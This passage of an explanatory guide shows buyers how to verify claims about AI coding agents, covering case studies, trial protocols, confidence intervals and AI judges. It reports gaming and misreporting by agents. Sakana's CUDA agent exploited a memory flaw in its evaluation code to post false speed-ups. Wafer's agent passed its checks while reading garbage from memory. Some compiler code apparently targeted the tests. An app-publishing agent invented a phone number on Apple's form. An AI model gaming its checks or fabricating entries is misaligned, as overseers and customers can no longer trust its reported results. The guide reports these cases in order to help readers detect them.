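One coding agent, directed by the developer, wrote about 20,000 lines of code. Around 14,000 of them were for the browser engine and Linux support, and the rest were for Windows and macOS. The developer published both the source code and a finished program, so anyone could test the browser without building it first. Willison downloaded the program and opened the same personal site as before. One image was missing, but everything else was in the right place.

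The smaller browser is evidence that displaying simple pages doesn't take hundreds of agents or a million lines of code. Imustaskforhelp, another Hacker News user, went further and thought it justified a more pessimistic answer to Cursor's question of whether more agents can produce more.

The comparison can't show whether coordinating hundreds of agents was worthwhile, because the two projects differed in more than the number of agents. A skilled engineer steered the single agent for three days, while Lin said that Cursor's agents received no new instructions after they started. Lin was also mainly interested in the system for coordinating agents, and had chosen a browser as a convenient test for it. A better test would run one, ten and hundreds of agents with the same instructions and budget. To compare the two browsers, someone could open the same 100 web pages in each and count how many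 display correctly.

### Anthropic's C compiler

On 5 February 2026 Anthropic published a compiler for the programming language C. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes how 16 agents worked on it for two weeks, using nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000 of model time to write 100,000 lines of code. Carlini reported that the compiler could build the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) for three kinds of processor and passed 99% of most standard compiler test suites.

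Users soon reported that the compiler failed on "Hello World", the simplest case. On their machines it couldn't find two standard files that nearly every C program needs, though it worked if they told it where the files were. The Linux kernel includes its own versions of such files, so the compiler could build millions of lines of Linux and still fail on a five-line program. A customer would have hit the failure in the first minute, but it was a set-up fault and said almost nothing about how well the compiler translated C. A test on a second, differently configured machine would have caught it before release.

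The use of outside tools is a bigger qualification. To turn C into a program, a compiler first translates it into assembly code, an assembler converts that into machine code, and a linker joins the pieces together. Anthropic's compiler did the first step. Carlini wrote that the agents had only begun to automate the other two, with buggy results, and that the demonstration video used the assembler and linker of GCC, a long-established free compiler.

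On ordinary PC processors, Anthropic's compiler also called GCC to compile the code that starts Linux. That code has to run in an old 16-bit mode and fit into 32 kilobytes, but the version from Anthropic's compiler took up more than 60 kilobytes. The other two kinds of processor didn't have this problem.

Carlini disclosed all this, and that the programs the compiler produced ran more slowly than those GCC produced with its optimisations switched off. Carlini also wrote that the compiler "depends only on the Rust standard library", which is true of its source code. But the compiler calls GCC as a separate program, so a checker who looked only at the list of components would miss it. Building and running everything on a machine without GCC would reveal the dependence.

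GCC also helped the agents find bugs. When all 16 got stuck on the same fault in the Linux build, Carlini wrote a test that compiled most of the files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault lay outside that selection. If it didn't, the agent could narrow the search by moving more files back to GCC. A buyer who wants agents to write something new will rarely have a finished, correct version to compare it with, so the agents may not do as well.

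Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, read the code and its history. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) called the compiler "real progress" and a milestone because the agents had kept many interdependent parts of a large system working together. It looked like a competent textbook design, the kind a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project, but Lattner saw "nothing novel" in it. Some parts seemed designed to pass the tests rather than to handle C programs in general, and the public bug list appeared to confirm that the compiler would struggle with programs outside its test suite.

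Earlier Claude models could not do this. Carlini had set them the same project, and even the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not build any large real project. An admirer could therefore call the new compiler impressive, while a critic could say that nobody should replace GCC with it. Both would be right, because the admirer is comparing it with what agents could do a few months earlier and the critic with what programmers already use. A buyer who reads praise or criticism of an artefact should look for the comparison behind it. Comparing the compiler with earlier agents' work helps predict what agents will do next year, but someone who needs a compiler this week needs to know how it compares with GCC.

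### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

Outsiders mostly asked whether the browser and the compiler worked. When the claim is a number, they also have to repeat the measurement, preferably with something changed.

In February 2025 the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that writes programs for Nvidia's graphics chips. Sakana said the agent could make common operations in PyTorch, a standard library for AI software, run 10 to 100 times as fast (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). The company published more than 17,000 of the agent's programs.

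Outside programmers reran a CUDA kernel that Sakana had listed as about 150 times as fast as PyTorch. They found that it took about three times as long as PyTorch, so the published figure was wrong by a factor of about 450.

The fault was in how Sakana checked the answers. Its test ran the PyTorch version, then released the memory containing the result. Next it ran the agent's program, which was given the same block of memory for its own result. The program left out much of the calculation, but the block still held the correct answer from the PyTorch run. The test found that the two answers matched and recorded a very short running time.

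Swapping the two steps exposed the error. A correct program should pass the check in either order, but the agent's program failed when it ran first because there was no correct answer in memory for it to reuse. After someone repaired the program to do the whole calculation, it was slower than PyTorch.

According to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, Lucas Beyer, then at OpenAI, pointed out that Sakana had run the speed test twice with "wildly different results", which should have made it stop and think. Before the launch, Sakana had also caught the agent reusing PyTorch's results and had thrown those results out, Halfacree reported. Sakana should then have assumed that there was more cheating to find.

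Within days Sakana apologised and acknowledged that the agent had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", a case of reward hacking. The company made the test stricter and promised a revised paper. Its chief executive, David Ha, now expected the true gain to be "closer to the 10% to 100% level", according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*.

Later measurements fall within that range. Seven months after the announcement, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reported Sakana's results with a newer version of the system. The system's programs appeared to run 3.13 times as fast as PyTorch on average across 200 standard tasks. The average fell to 1.49 once Sakana excluded tasks the agent could exploit, some of which had produced false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

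*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reports a lower figure from an outside review of Sakana's original programs. For each of 59 tasks, researchers had an AI model read Sakana's fastest program. If the program cheated or only called PyTorch's own functions, they moved on to the next fastest. They went through 450 programs and accepted one for each of 52 tasks. The accepted programs were 1.13 times as fast as PyTorch on average. The researchers used Sakana's timings instead of rerunning the programs, so they checked whether the programs did the work but not whether Sakana had timed them correctly.

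A checker can rule out some claims without running anything, by working out the shortest time the hardware would allow. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* gives an example for Nvidia's H100 chip. Multiplying two square matrices of size N takes about 2N³ arithmetic operations. For N = 4096 that is 137 billion operations, and the chip can do at most about 990 trillion a second at the precision in the example. The multiplication therefore takes at least

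137 × 10⁹ / (990 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.138 milliseconds.

The chip needs at least 0.138 milliseconds for the arithmetic and at least 0.029 milliseconds to move the data. It can do both at once, so the minimum time for the multiplication is 0.138 milliseconds. If PyTorch takes 0.2 milliseconds, no program that does the full multiplication on that chip can be more than about 1.45 times as fast (0.2 / 0.138), so a claim of 100 times must be wrong.

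A genuine speed-up may be large largely because the original program was slow. One of Sakana's highest reported speed-ups, about 57 times, was for multiplying by a diagonal matrix, which contains zeros everywhere except along one line. A program that skips the zeros does far less work than a general multiplication. Sakana reported speed-ups of only 1.24 and 1.4 times for two complete image-recognition models. If an operation takes up a share f of a program's running time and becomes s times as fast, the whole program becomes 1 / (1 − f + f/s) times as fast. At f = 10%, a 57-fold speed-up makes the whole program only about 11% faster.

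Agents still find such loopholes. In January 2026 the company Wafer described a program from its own agent that appeared to be 104 times as fast as PyTorch. According to Wafer's *Case Study* (2026), the program was reading garbage from memory, and it passed every check until Wafer added one for whether it gives the same output each time. Running a program twice on the same input, changing the input, or reordering the tests takes almost no effort.

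### Results that are easy to confirm

Some problems take a long search to solve, but anyone can check the answer quickly. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026) reports that an internal Claude model solved such a problem in under half an hour. The problem was to explain the origin of the "seed" numbers behind widely used US standards for elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects messages and digital signatures. The National Security Agency had supplied the seeds for a standard adopted in 2000 but did not explain them, and some people suspected that it had chosen them to create a secret weakness. The model found that they came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock, which makes a deliberate weakness much less plausible.

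The engineer Filippo Valsorda reported in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) that he had reproduced the result. He had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier. Others can reproduce the result by starting the generator at the right time and comparing its output with the published seeds.

A match is extremely unlikely to be a coincidence. Each seed is 160 bits long, so there are 2¹⁶⁰ possible values. Trying every second in ten years as a starting time would take about 3 × 10⁸ attempts, and the chance of matching a given seed by accident would be about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰. The checker doesn't need to trust Anthropic, because they can compare the numbers themselves.

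A computer-checked proof is similar. The author writes it in a formal language, and a proof checker, a fairly small program, tests whether every step follows from the previous ones. In September 2026 OpenAI published such a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the proof shows that they can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

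The computer-checked proof settles the theorem, so a reader doesn't have to follow the argument. The reader still has to read the checked statement, including its definitions and any assumptions, and compare it with the announcement. In this case the statement includes the outside force. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof without such a force in November, as Terence Tao describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026). Someone who read only the headlines might think the two results were the same.

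### Checking how the agents did it

The Navier–Stokes proof doesn't show how much the agents did on their own or who deserves credit for the method. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work he was doing with Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool, and the company says his prompts in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. Checking the proof can't settle the dispute, because the proof's validity doesn't depend on which account is right.

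The dispute matters to a firm that wants to hire agents to solve its own open problems. The firm needs to know whether the agents started from a researcher's unpublished method, because it may have no such method to give them. An engineering firm that only needs the theorem can use it regardless of who had the idea.

The same question arises with the compiler. Carlini wrote that the agents worked without active human intervention, but also that most of the human effort went into the tests and the environment around them. Near the end, the agents kept breaking old features when they added new ones, so Carlini built automatic tests to stop this. The comparison with GCC was also Carlini's idea. The $20,000 doesn't include Carlini's time, and a company without such a skilled researcher might spend the same amount and get much less. There is a similar but smaller uncertainty about the seeds. Valsorda's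 check confirms where they came from, but not that the model needed under half an hour or how much guidance it had.

A project's commit history helps only a little in determining whether a person stepped in. On Hacker News, a user asked wilsonzlin what Cursor had done after people failed to compile the browser, and who had made certain commits. Each commit carries an author's name, but anyone can change the setting that supplies it, and a person or an agent can commit code the other wrote. Sudden large additions, or fixes that appear just after public complaints, are good reasons to ask about human involvement, but they don't prove it.

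Finished files can mislead even when nobody is hiding anything. The developer of the one-agent browser put official web specifications into the project for the agent to consult, but later said, in a reply under a comment by hedgehog on Hacker News, that judging by the session logs the agent had never seen them. An outsider who saw the specifications in the project would naturally assume that the agent had worked from them.

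If a vendor says its agents worked alone, the checker should ask for the logs as well as the code. The vendor should also provide the original instructions, everything the agents had access to at the start, a dated list of the changes people made to the tests or scaffold along the way, and the number of times it tried the project before the published version. Cursor's claim of a week without human help may well be true, since Lin said people could stop the agents but not redirect them, but outsiders would need those records to confirm it.

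## Testing the agent on your own tasks

A published browser or compiler shows what an agent did once, on a project the vendor chose. A buyer has to run a trial to find out how often an agent will finish the buyer's own work. A small lab's trial of Devin is a good starting point.

### Answer.AI's month with Devin

In January 2025 Husain and colleagues at Answer.AI, a research and development lab, reported on 20 real tasks their team had given Devin over a month. They counted 14 failures, three successes and three inconclusive results. Devin copied data from a Notion database into a Google spreadsheet in about an hour, with only a few minutes of a person's attention. It also spent more than a day trying to put several applications into one deployment on the hosting service Railway, something Railway doesn't support.

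The team tested Devin on work it wanted done, and published all 20 tasks with a comment on each. It also noted some of the time people spent. One member spent several hours on Devin's attempts at a feature, then gave up and wrote the feature without Devin in about 90 minutes.

The test's weaknesses are easy to fix. The team didn't draw its tasks at random. The first two succeeded, which encouraged it to continue, and the other 18 produced one success. The person who set a task also judged the result, knowing that Devin had done the work. The team counted research for a chatbot as a success because the code was useful, though partly wrong, and recorded a debugging task as inconclusive even though Devin had been no help. A criterion written beforehand would have settled both cases. Devin also seems to have tried most tasks only once, so some failures may have been bad luck.

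The team couldn't find a pattern in which tasks succeeded. All three successes were among the 11 tasks that involved new projects or research; the other nine tasks involved existing code. But three successes spread at random over 20 tasks would all land among those 11 about 14% of the time, so 20 tasks are too few to tell whether the difference was real.

### What three successes out of 20 can show

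Tangermann, in *Blame Devin*, reported the result as a success rate of "just 15 percent". Another 20 tasks of the same kind would probably have given a different figure. A 95% confidence interval shows how different, by giving the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson interval suits small trials. For k successes in n tasks, with p = k/n and z = 1.96, its two ends are

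(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 3 successes in 20 tasks, the interval is (0.15 + 0.096 ± 0.184) / 1.192, or about 5% to 36%. If many teams each drew 20 tasks at random from the same pool and calculated the interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the agent's true success rate on that pool. An agent that completes half of the tasks in the pool would succeed on three or fewer out of 20 only about 0.1% of the time, so the trial is strong evidence against a claim of 50%. However, it doesn't show whether the agent completes one task in ten or one in three.

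The formula in many textbooks, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives −1% to 31% here, but a success rate can't be negative. After ten successes in ten runs, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the agent could never fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that even with 100 questions, the formula's "95%" intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests. A table in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives the Wilson interval for every possible result of ten runs: 72% to 100% for ten successes, for example, and 49% to 94% for eight.

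The interval accounts only for luck in which tasks came up and how the runs went, not for hand-picked tasks or generous grading. With more generous grading, Answer.AI could have counted its three inconclusive results as successes, and the rate would have been 30% with an interval of 15% to 52%.

### What later evidence says about Devin

Since then, researchers have counted how often Devin's work on GitHub is accepted. A coding agent usually submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that the people running the project either merge or reject.

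Two academic studies started from *AIDev* (2026), a public dataset of 932,791 pull requests by coding agents. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) counted only pull requests that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) looked at popular Python projects and did not require a review. Amplifying's tracking page, *Devin* (2026), covers public GitHub more broadly, and an earlier version (Amplifying, 2026) has figures for the summer.

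| Source | Period | Devin's pull requests | Share merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinna and colleagues | December 2024 to July 2025 | 2,252 | 62% |
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | November 2024 to November 2025 | 1,355 | 38% (43% after adjusting for differences between projects) |
| Amplifying | 22 June to 16 August 2026 | 63,599 | 60% |
| Amplifying | 24 August to 18 October 2026 | 83,590 | 70% |

The first two rows differ by 24 points although their periods overlap, probably because the researchers selected different pull requests. Pinna and colleagues found that Devin's acceptance rate rose from about 60% to 80% over 32 weeks, but Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found no consistent trend. In the Python projects, people's own pull requests did much better, with about 85% merged.

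A merge rate can overstate Devin's success rate, because it may leave out tasks that Devin abandons before opening a pull request. Merged work may also have needed a lot of help. In one project, a reviewer told Devin not to edit a certain file, then had to tell it again to undo the changes, and merged the work after several rounds. People also seem to merge some pull requests without looking closely. Amplifying found no review on GitHub for 87% of the merged pull requests, and the median time to merge was 23 minutes in a sample of 120, though some people may have checked the code elsewhere.

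If an agent's merged code were worse than human code, developers might have to change it sooner. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) made 22 comparisons between Devin's code and human code. When each line counted as independent evidence, people or agents modified Devin's code sooner in 15 of them. But one commit often changes many lines in a project at once, and after the researchers allowed for this, only three comparisons showed a difference, no more than they got by shuffling the agent and human labels. They found no difference when they compared code within the same projects.

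The 15% figure is now out of date. Devin has 70% of its pull requests merged. Assuming the merged work is sound, a 15% completion rate today would mean that Devin submits a pull request for only about a fifth of the tasks it starts, which seems unlikely. The product has also changed. *Cognition launches Devin Bots, a persistent software development agent* (Shao, 2026) describes a version that can oversee projects for days or weeks.

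The old finding that Devin needs supervision has held up better. Cognition, which has an incentive to praise its product, wrote in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) that its experience with Devin suggests agentic software engineering "remains far from solved". It said models struggle to work out what users want and to anticipate the long-term effects of their changes, so people have to intervene. Devin may also still be weaker at some tasks. Pinna and colleagues found that developers accepted 46% of its bug fixes, against 83% for OpenAI's Codex. People may have given the two agents different bugs, so a buyer choosing between them still needs a trial.

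### A protocol for the trial

A buyer can adapt these steps to most office or software tasks.

1. Write down the claim, the agent's version, and the result that would lead to a purchase, such as "at least 75% of tasks completed, at under $8 each". Date the document and send it to someone outside the project, as a simple form of preregistration.
2. List every task of the relevant kind from the past three months. Decide which to exclude and why, then let a random number generator choose from the rest. Don't replace a task because it looks awkward.
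3. Restore the files, inbox or database to the state they were in before anyone did the task. Remove the finished work, or the agent may find it and copy it.
4. Ask someone who knows the work to write a success criterion for each task before any run. Include what the agent should do if the task turns out to be impossible, and count inconclusive results as failures.
5. Set a limit on money, time and minutes of staff help for each run. A run that reaches a limit without succeeding is a failure.
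6. Give the same tasks, limits and criteria to a baseline. This can be the tool the company uses now, or an employee who hasn't seen the tasks before.
7. Run each task three times with the agent, from a fresh copy each time and in random order. Give every run a number when it starts.
8. Remove anything that shows who did the work, mix the results, and grade them.
9. Report all runs, the success rate with its interval, the cost per completed task, and the minutes staff spent.

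The criterion for success should describe the outcome and leave the method open. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains that some tests in SWE-bench Verified failed to do this because people had written them to check one specific change. A company's old invoices or reports can cause the same problem if the grader expects the agent's work to match them exactly.

An agent tends to get similar results on tasks from the same project or customer, so each adds less information than a task from a new source. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured this on SWE-bench Verified. Forty tasks from two code projects gave about as much information as 26 drawn at random from the whole benchmark, while five tasks from each of eight projects gave at least as much as 40 random ones. Near-copies add even less information. When Qiu drew 100 maths problems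 from 10 templates instead of 100 templates, the typical error in the score rose from 2.7 to 9.2 points.

### How many tasks the trial needs

The interval narrows slowly as a trial grows, as the table shows for an agent that completes 90% of its tasks.

| Result | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 70% to 97% |
| 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 180 of 200 | 85% to 93% |

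The higher the claimed reliability, the more runs a tester needs to support it. If an agent's true success rate is r, the chance that it completes n independent runs without a failure is rⁿ. To support "at least 95% reliable" with 95% confidence, a tester needs a streak of successes that an agent with a success rate of exactly 95% would achieve less than 5% of the time. That takes 59 runs, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.049. "At least 99% reliable" takes 299. The runs should be on different tasks, because 59 successes at the same task only support a claim about that task.

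One failure doesn't prove the claim false. Even an agent that is 98% reliable has only about a 30% chance of completing 59 runs without a failure. A tester who expects an occasional failure can plan for 93 runs and allow one failure, but has to decide this before starting. If the tester starts with 59 runs and extends the test to 93 only after a failure, an agent that is exactly 95% reliable has about a 7.5% chance of passing instead of 5%.

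Comparing two systems takes more tasks than most buyers expect. Suppose the current tool completes 60% of tasks and the new agent 75%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the "power" of the test), at the usual 5% significance level, the number of tasks each system needs is

n = [1.96√(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84√(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² / (a − b)²

where a and b are the two rates and m is their average. With 0.60 and 0.75, n is about 152. That is the number if each system gets its own random set of tasks.

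Giving both systems the same tasks usually reduces the number of tasks needed to detect a difference between them, because a hard task then counts against both. The number needed depends on how often only one system succeeds. If the new agent alone completes 20% of the tasks and the old tool alone completes 5%, about 85 tasks are enough. Sharing tasks doesn't reduce the number if one system's success at a task doesn't help predict the other's.

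A buyer who can't run 85 tasks can run 40, as long as the decision doesn't depend on detecting a 15-point difference in success rate. For example, an agent that costs a tenth as much as the current tool may be worth buying even if the trial can't show which succeeds more often.

### Repeating each task

An agent with a high average success rate on single steps can still fail often on longer jobs. If a job has eight steps and the agent has a 90% chance of completing each one, it will finish the whole job only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). To finish nine jobs in ten, it would need a success rate of about 98.7% per step. These figures assume that the steps are independent and that nobody fixes errors along the way.

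Agents that operate a computer may complete a task once but fail when they repeat it. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Li et al., 2026) reports that agents completed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% all ten times.

One run per task can't show whether an agent succeeds consistently on the same tasks. Suppose one agent always completes the same 60% of tasks, and another has a 60% chance on every task. Both would score about 60%. If each task were run three times, the first agent would succeed either every time or never on a given task, while the second would have mixed results on about 72% of tasks. The first agent is much easier to use, because the buyer can learn which tasks to give it. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) proves that an honest interval based on one run per task may have to stay wide because the tester can't rule out disagreement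 between runs.

If the buyer only wants the average, adding tasks is better than repeating them. For the first agent, running 40 tasks three times each estimates the average no more precisely than running them once, while 120 different tasks would estimate it much more precisely. Three runs is a compromise. Developers need many more to detect tiny improvements, which buyers seldom have a reason to care about. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that detecting a gain of two percentage points takes about nine runs of a whole benchmark per agent, and detecting a gain of one point takes 36.

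### Grading without knowing who did the work

Someone who wants the agent to succeed, or fears being replaced by it, may grade its work differently from a colleague's work. Neither should grade alone, and graders should not know which system produced each piece of work.

For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked project maintainers to review AI-written fixes that had passed the benchmark's automatic tests, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. The Decoder's *Half of AI written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI contributions and would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. LeadDev's *AI generated code passes far more automated tests than human* puts the share rejected between half and two-thirds, depending on the model.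 The models are old now, but a buyer who lets software grade code could still count work that maintainers would reject.

METR also mixed in the original human repairs to see how strict the reviewers were. Suppose graders accept 45 of 100 results from an agent, but only 75 of 100 pieces of past work that customers were happy with. The graders are apparently stricter than the customers, so 60% (45/75) is a fairer estimate than 45% of how the agent compares with past work.

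To hide who produced each result, an assistant can copy all results into the same format and remove names, dates and the agent's closing message. Graders may still recognize the agent from long, neatly formatted answers. They can write down who they think produced each result, and if they are right far more often than chance, the report should mention that the grading wasn't really blind.

### Using an AI model as the grader

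A trial that runs the agent three times and a baseline once on each of 40 tasks produces 160 results. Grading them at 15 minutes each takes 40 hours, so many testers give the job to another AI model, called a judge or verifier.

In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured how often such judges are wrong. They had agents do 24 investment banking tasks, such as building a financial model in a spreadsheet. Each task had a rubric of roughly 100 yes-or-no criteria. Two bankers independently checked all 2,464 criteria, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements and corrected mistakes.

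The bankers agreed on 92.1% of the criteria. The work met about two-thirds of the criteria, and two people answering "met" that often at random would agree about 55% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the most that was possible above chance. Here it was (0.921 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553), or 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Four AI judges then graded the same work, all using the model Gemini 3 Flash. They disagreed with the final human verdict on 9.2%, 10.3%, 11.1% and 18.5% of the criteria. Gandalf, which the researchers built, was the most accurate. On a set of other models, a similar outside tool called RewardKit did about as well and cost less. One pass by Gandalf over all 24 tasks cost about $10.

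The judge's error rate depended on the kind of check. Gandalf was wrong on 4.8% of criteria that compared a figure with its source, but on about 16% of those about a document's appearance and 15% of those that traced a value from one file to another. A buyer could leave the first kind to the judge and have people check the others.

The direction of a judge's errors matters too. Gandalf accepted 14% of the criteria that the work didn't meet and rejected 7% of those it did. When the researchers switched Gandalf to GPT-6.1 Sol, it accepted only about 3% of the unmet criteria but rejected 16% of the met ones, and its overall accuracy hardly changed. A vendor could therefore raise its agent's results by choosing a lenient judge.

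A judge's small errors add up if a task counts as a success only when it meets every criterion. If a judge has a 7% chance of wrongly marking each of ten criteria as unmet, and the errors are independent, it would fail about half of all perfect results.

A judge also needs access to whatever the agent changed. On a second set of tasks, which included managing appointments and messages, Gandalf could query the applications and was wrong on 5.3% of the criteria. Archipelago, which had been nearly as accurate as Gandalf on the banking tasks, had only a text snapshot of the results and was wrong on 21.8%.

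To check a judge, the buyer has people grade a sample of results without seeing the judge's verdicts. Suppose the judge passes 120 of 200 results, or 60%. The buyer draws 50 of the passes and 50 of the failures at random. If people reject 10 of the 50 passes and accept 5 of the 50 failures, the estimated number of real successes is 120 × 0.8 + 80 × 0.1 = 104, or 52%. This estimate is rough, since 10 wrong passes out of 50 could mean a true error rate anywhere from 11% to 33%.

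The buyer should compare the judge's grades with human grades separately for the agent and the baseline, in case the judge favours one style of work. Two people should also grade some of the same results. If they agree only 80% of the time, the criteria probably need rewriting before anyone can attribute disagreements to errors by the judge.

### Signs that a trial has gone wrong

Most problems leave traces in the data, provided the buyer kept a record of every run.

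| Problem | How it shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks are too easy | The agent and the baseline both complete nearly everything | Compare the mix of tasks with three months of real work, and draw again |
| The vendor's staff tune the agent during the trial | Its success rate jumps partway through while the baseline's doesn't, or the version or settings change | Keep a third of the tasks secret until the end |
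| Someone leaves out retries | The bill or usage log shows more runs than the results table, or run numbers are missing | Count every run that started |
| Files remain from an earlier run | Second and third runs succeed more often and finish faster than first runs | Start each run from a fresh copy |
| Someone relaxes the criteria | Many results count as "partly successful", or the criteria have a later date than the runs | Grade again by the original criteria |

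A trial can end up with easy tasks by accident. Across the five agents that Pinna and colleagues studied, developers accepted 82% of changes to documentation but 66% of new features. A trial made up mostly of documentation tasks would overstate how well an agent writes new features.

Uncounted retries can raise a measured success rate as much as a better agent would. An agent with a 60% chance of success per run will score 84% if someone restarts each failure once without recording it (1 − 0.4²), assuming the runs are independent. If the buyer plans to allow retries in daily use, the trial can allow them too, as long as the cost per task includes the extra runs and the time spent spotting failures.

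Tuning by the vendor can be legitimate, since many customers get help with setup. But if the agent goes from completing 12 of 20 tasks to 18 of 20, the vendor's staff may have improved it in general or only fixed the tasks they had seen. The buyer can find out by freezing the settings and running tasks the vendor hasn't seen. The buyer can also add the cost of the staff's hours to the agent's price.

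## Setting one long real-world task and reading the logs

A trial with 40 tasks and three runs of each is affordable when a run costs a few dollars, but at $1,000 a run it costs $120,000. Some vendors also make claims that can't be tested with short tasks, such as that an agent can work on one project for a week. In either case, a checker can set one long task, watch the agent closely and read the log afterwards.

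Kapoor and colleagues call this an open-world evaluation. The task would usually take a person days or weeks, and the agent normally works with real websites and services. People may help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability under test. Experts then judge the run mainly by reading the log instead of calculating an average score. The method suits testing whether an agent can do something at all.

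### Publishing an app in the App Store

Kapoor and colleagues set up CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) to run such tests regularly. For the first one, they had an agent build and publish an iPhone app. They kept the app simple because they were more interested in the publishing process. Apple requires developers to sign the app digitally, prepare screenshots, put a privacy policy online, fill in questionnaires and satisfy a reviewer.

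The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. It had a virtual Mac with very broad permissions, and accounts with GitHub, Gmail and Apple's developer programme. The main criterion was whether the app got published. The team also counted interventions and separated unavoidable ones from those caused by the agent's limitations. They told the agent about this count, but said it could freely hand over obstacles such as CAPTCHAs.

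The team started with two dry runs, which stopped before contacting Apple, and fixed faults in the scaffold. Setup took about eight person-hours and $50.

In the real run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish its privacy policy and submit the app for review. Apple approved it ten days later. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) gives the app's name as Breathe Easy. The app works, but its sound switch does nothing and a screenshot in its store listing has obvious formatting errors, so Apple's approval was only a rough sign of quality. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the test didn't show how the agent would handle a rejection.

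The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app accounted for $25, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied. The team had set the agent to wake every five minutes instead of OpenClaw's usual 30. Partway through the wait, the agent began, unprompted, to hand the checks to subagents (helpers that didn't need the whole record of the run) and to keep shorter daily notes. This cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3. Ten days at the original rate would have cost $8,400.

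The team learned about this saving from the log, which also showed that the agent had made up a phone number for Apple's form, using one reserved for fiction. It could have asked the team, as it did when it couldn't find its login details. Nobody noticed until a later review of the log, and Apple approved the app anyway. A business that plans to let an agent fill in tax or insurance forms would want to know about this behavior before buying.

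### A harder test with research questions

The second CRUX evaluation, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), came out in July. The team took the central questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was whether a language model's "persona" can be broken down into traits that developers can adjust separately. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate on new data.

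For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented graphics chips to produce a paper. Researchers who had written the original papers graded the results on the conference's scale of 1 to 6, giving one paper a 2 ("Reject") and the other a 1 ("Strong Reject").

The agents handled nearly all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. But they dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewing tools criticised their drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of rethinking the research. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

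The team repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex to check whether OpenClaw was the problem. That agent had the opposite trouble with its budget, using up the $3,000 in just over two days, but it also failed to make a new contribution.

The graders knew that AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way, so they may have been harsh. But some faults don't depend on taste. Both papers exceeded the page limit, and one had no figures in its main text, while the human version had 15. The study also discloses that some of its leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Twelve collaborators recorded predictions before seeing any results. Their median estimate of the chance of at least a "Weak Accept" was 30%, so the rejections were not very surprising. However, nine of the 11 who answered a question about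 the engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, which didn't happen.

Both models are now out of date. Agents have since proved the Navier–Stokes result, so someone would have to repeat the test to find out whether current models still give up on good ideas too early.

### Sorting the interventions

The app test had five interventions, and Kapoor and colleagues counted only one against the agent. A checker can sort interventions by asking three questions:

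- Would the obstacle have stopped any software, however capable? Then an outside rule caused it.
- Did something break that the agent didn't control? Then the cause was infrastructure.
- Did the agent already have what it needed, or was it bad at part of the job? Then the agent failed.

The table applies these questions to both evaluations.

| What people did | Why | Cause |
|---|---|---|
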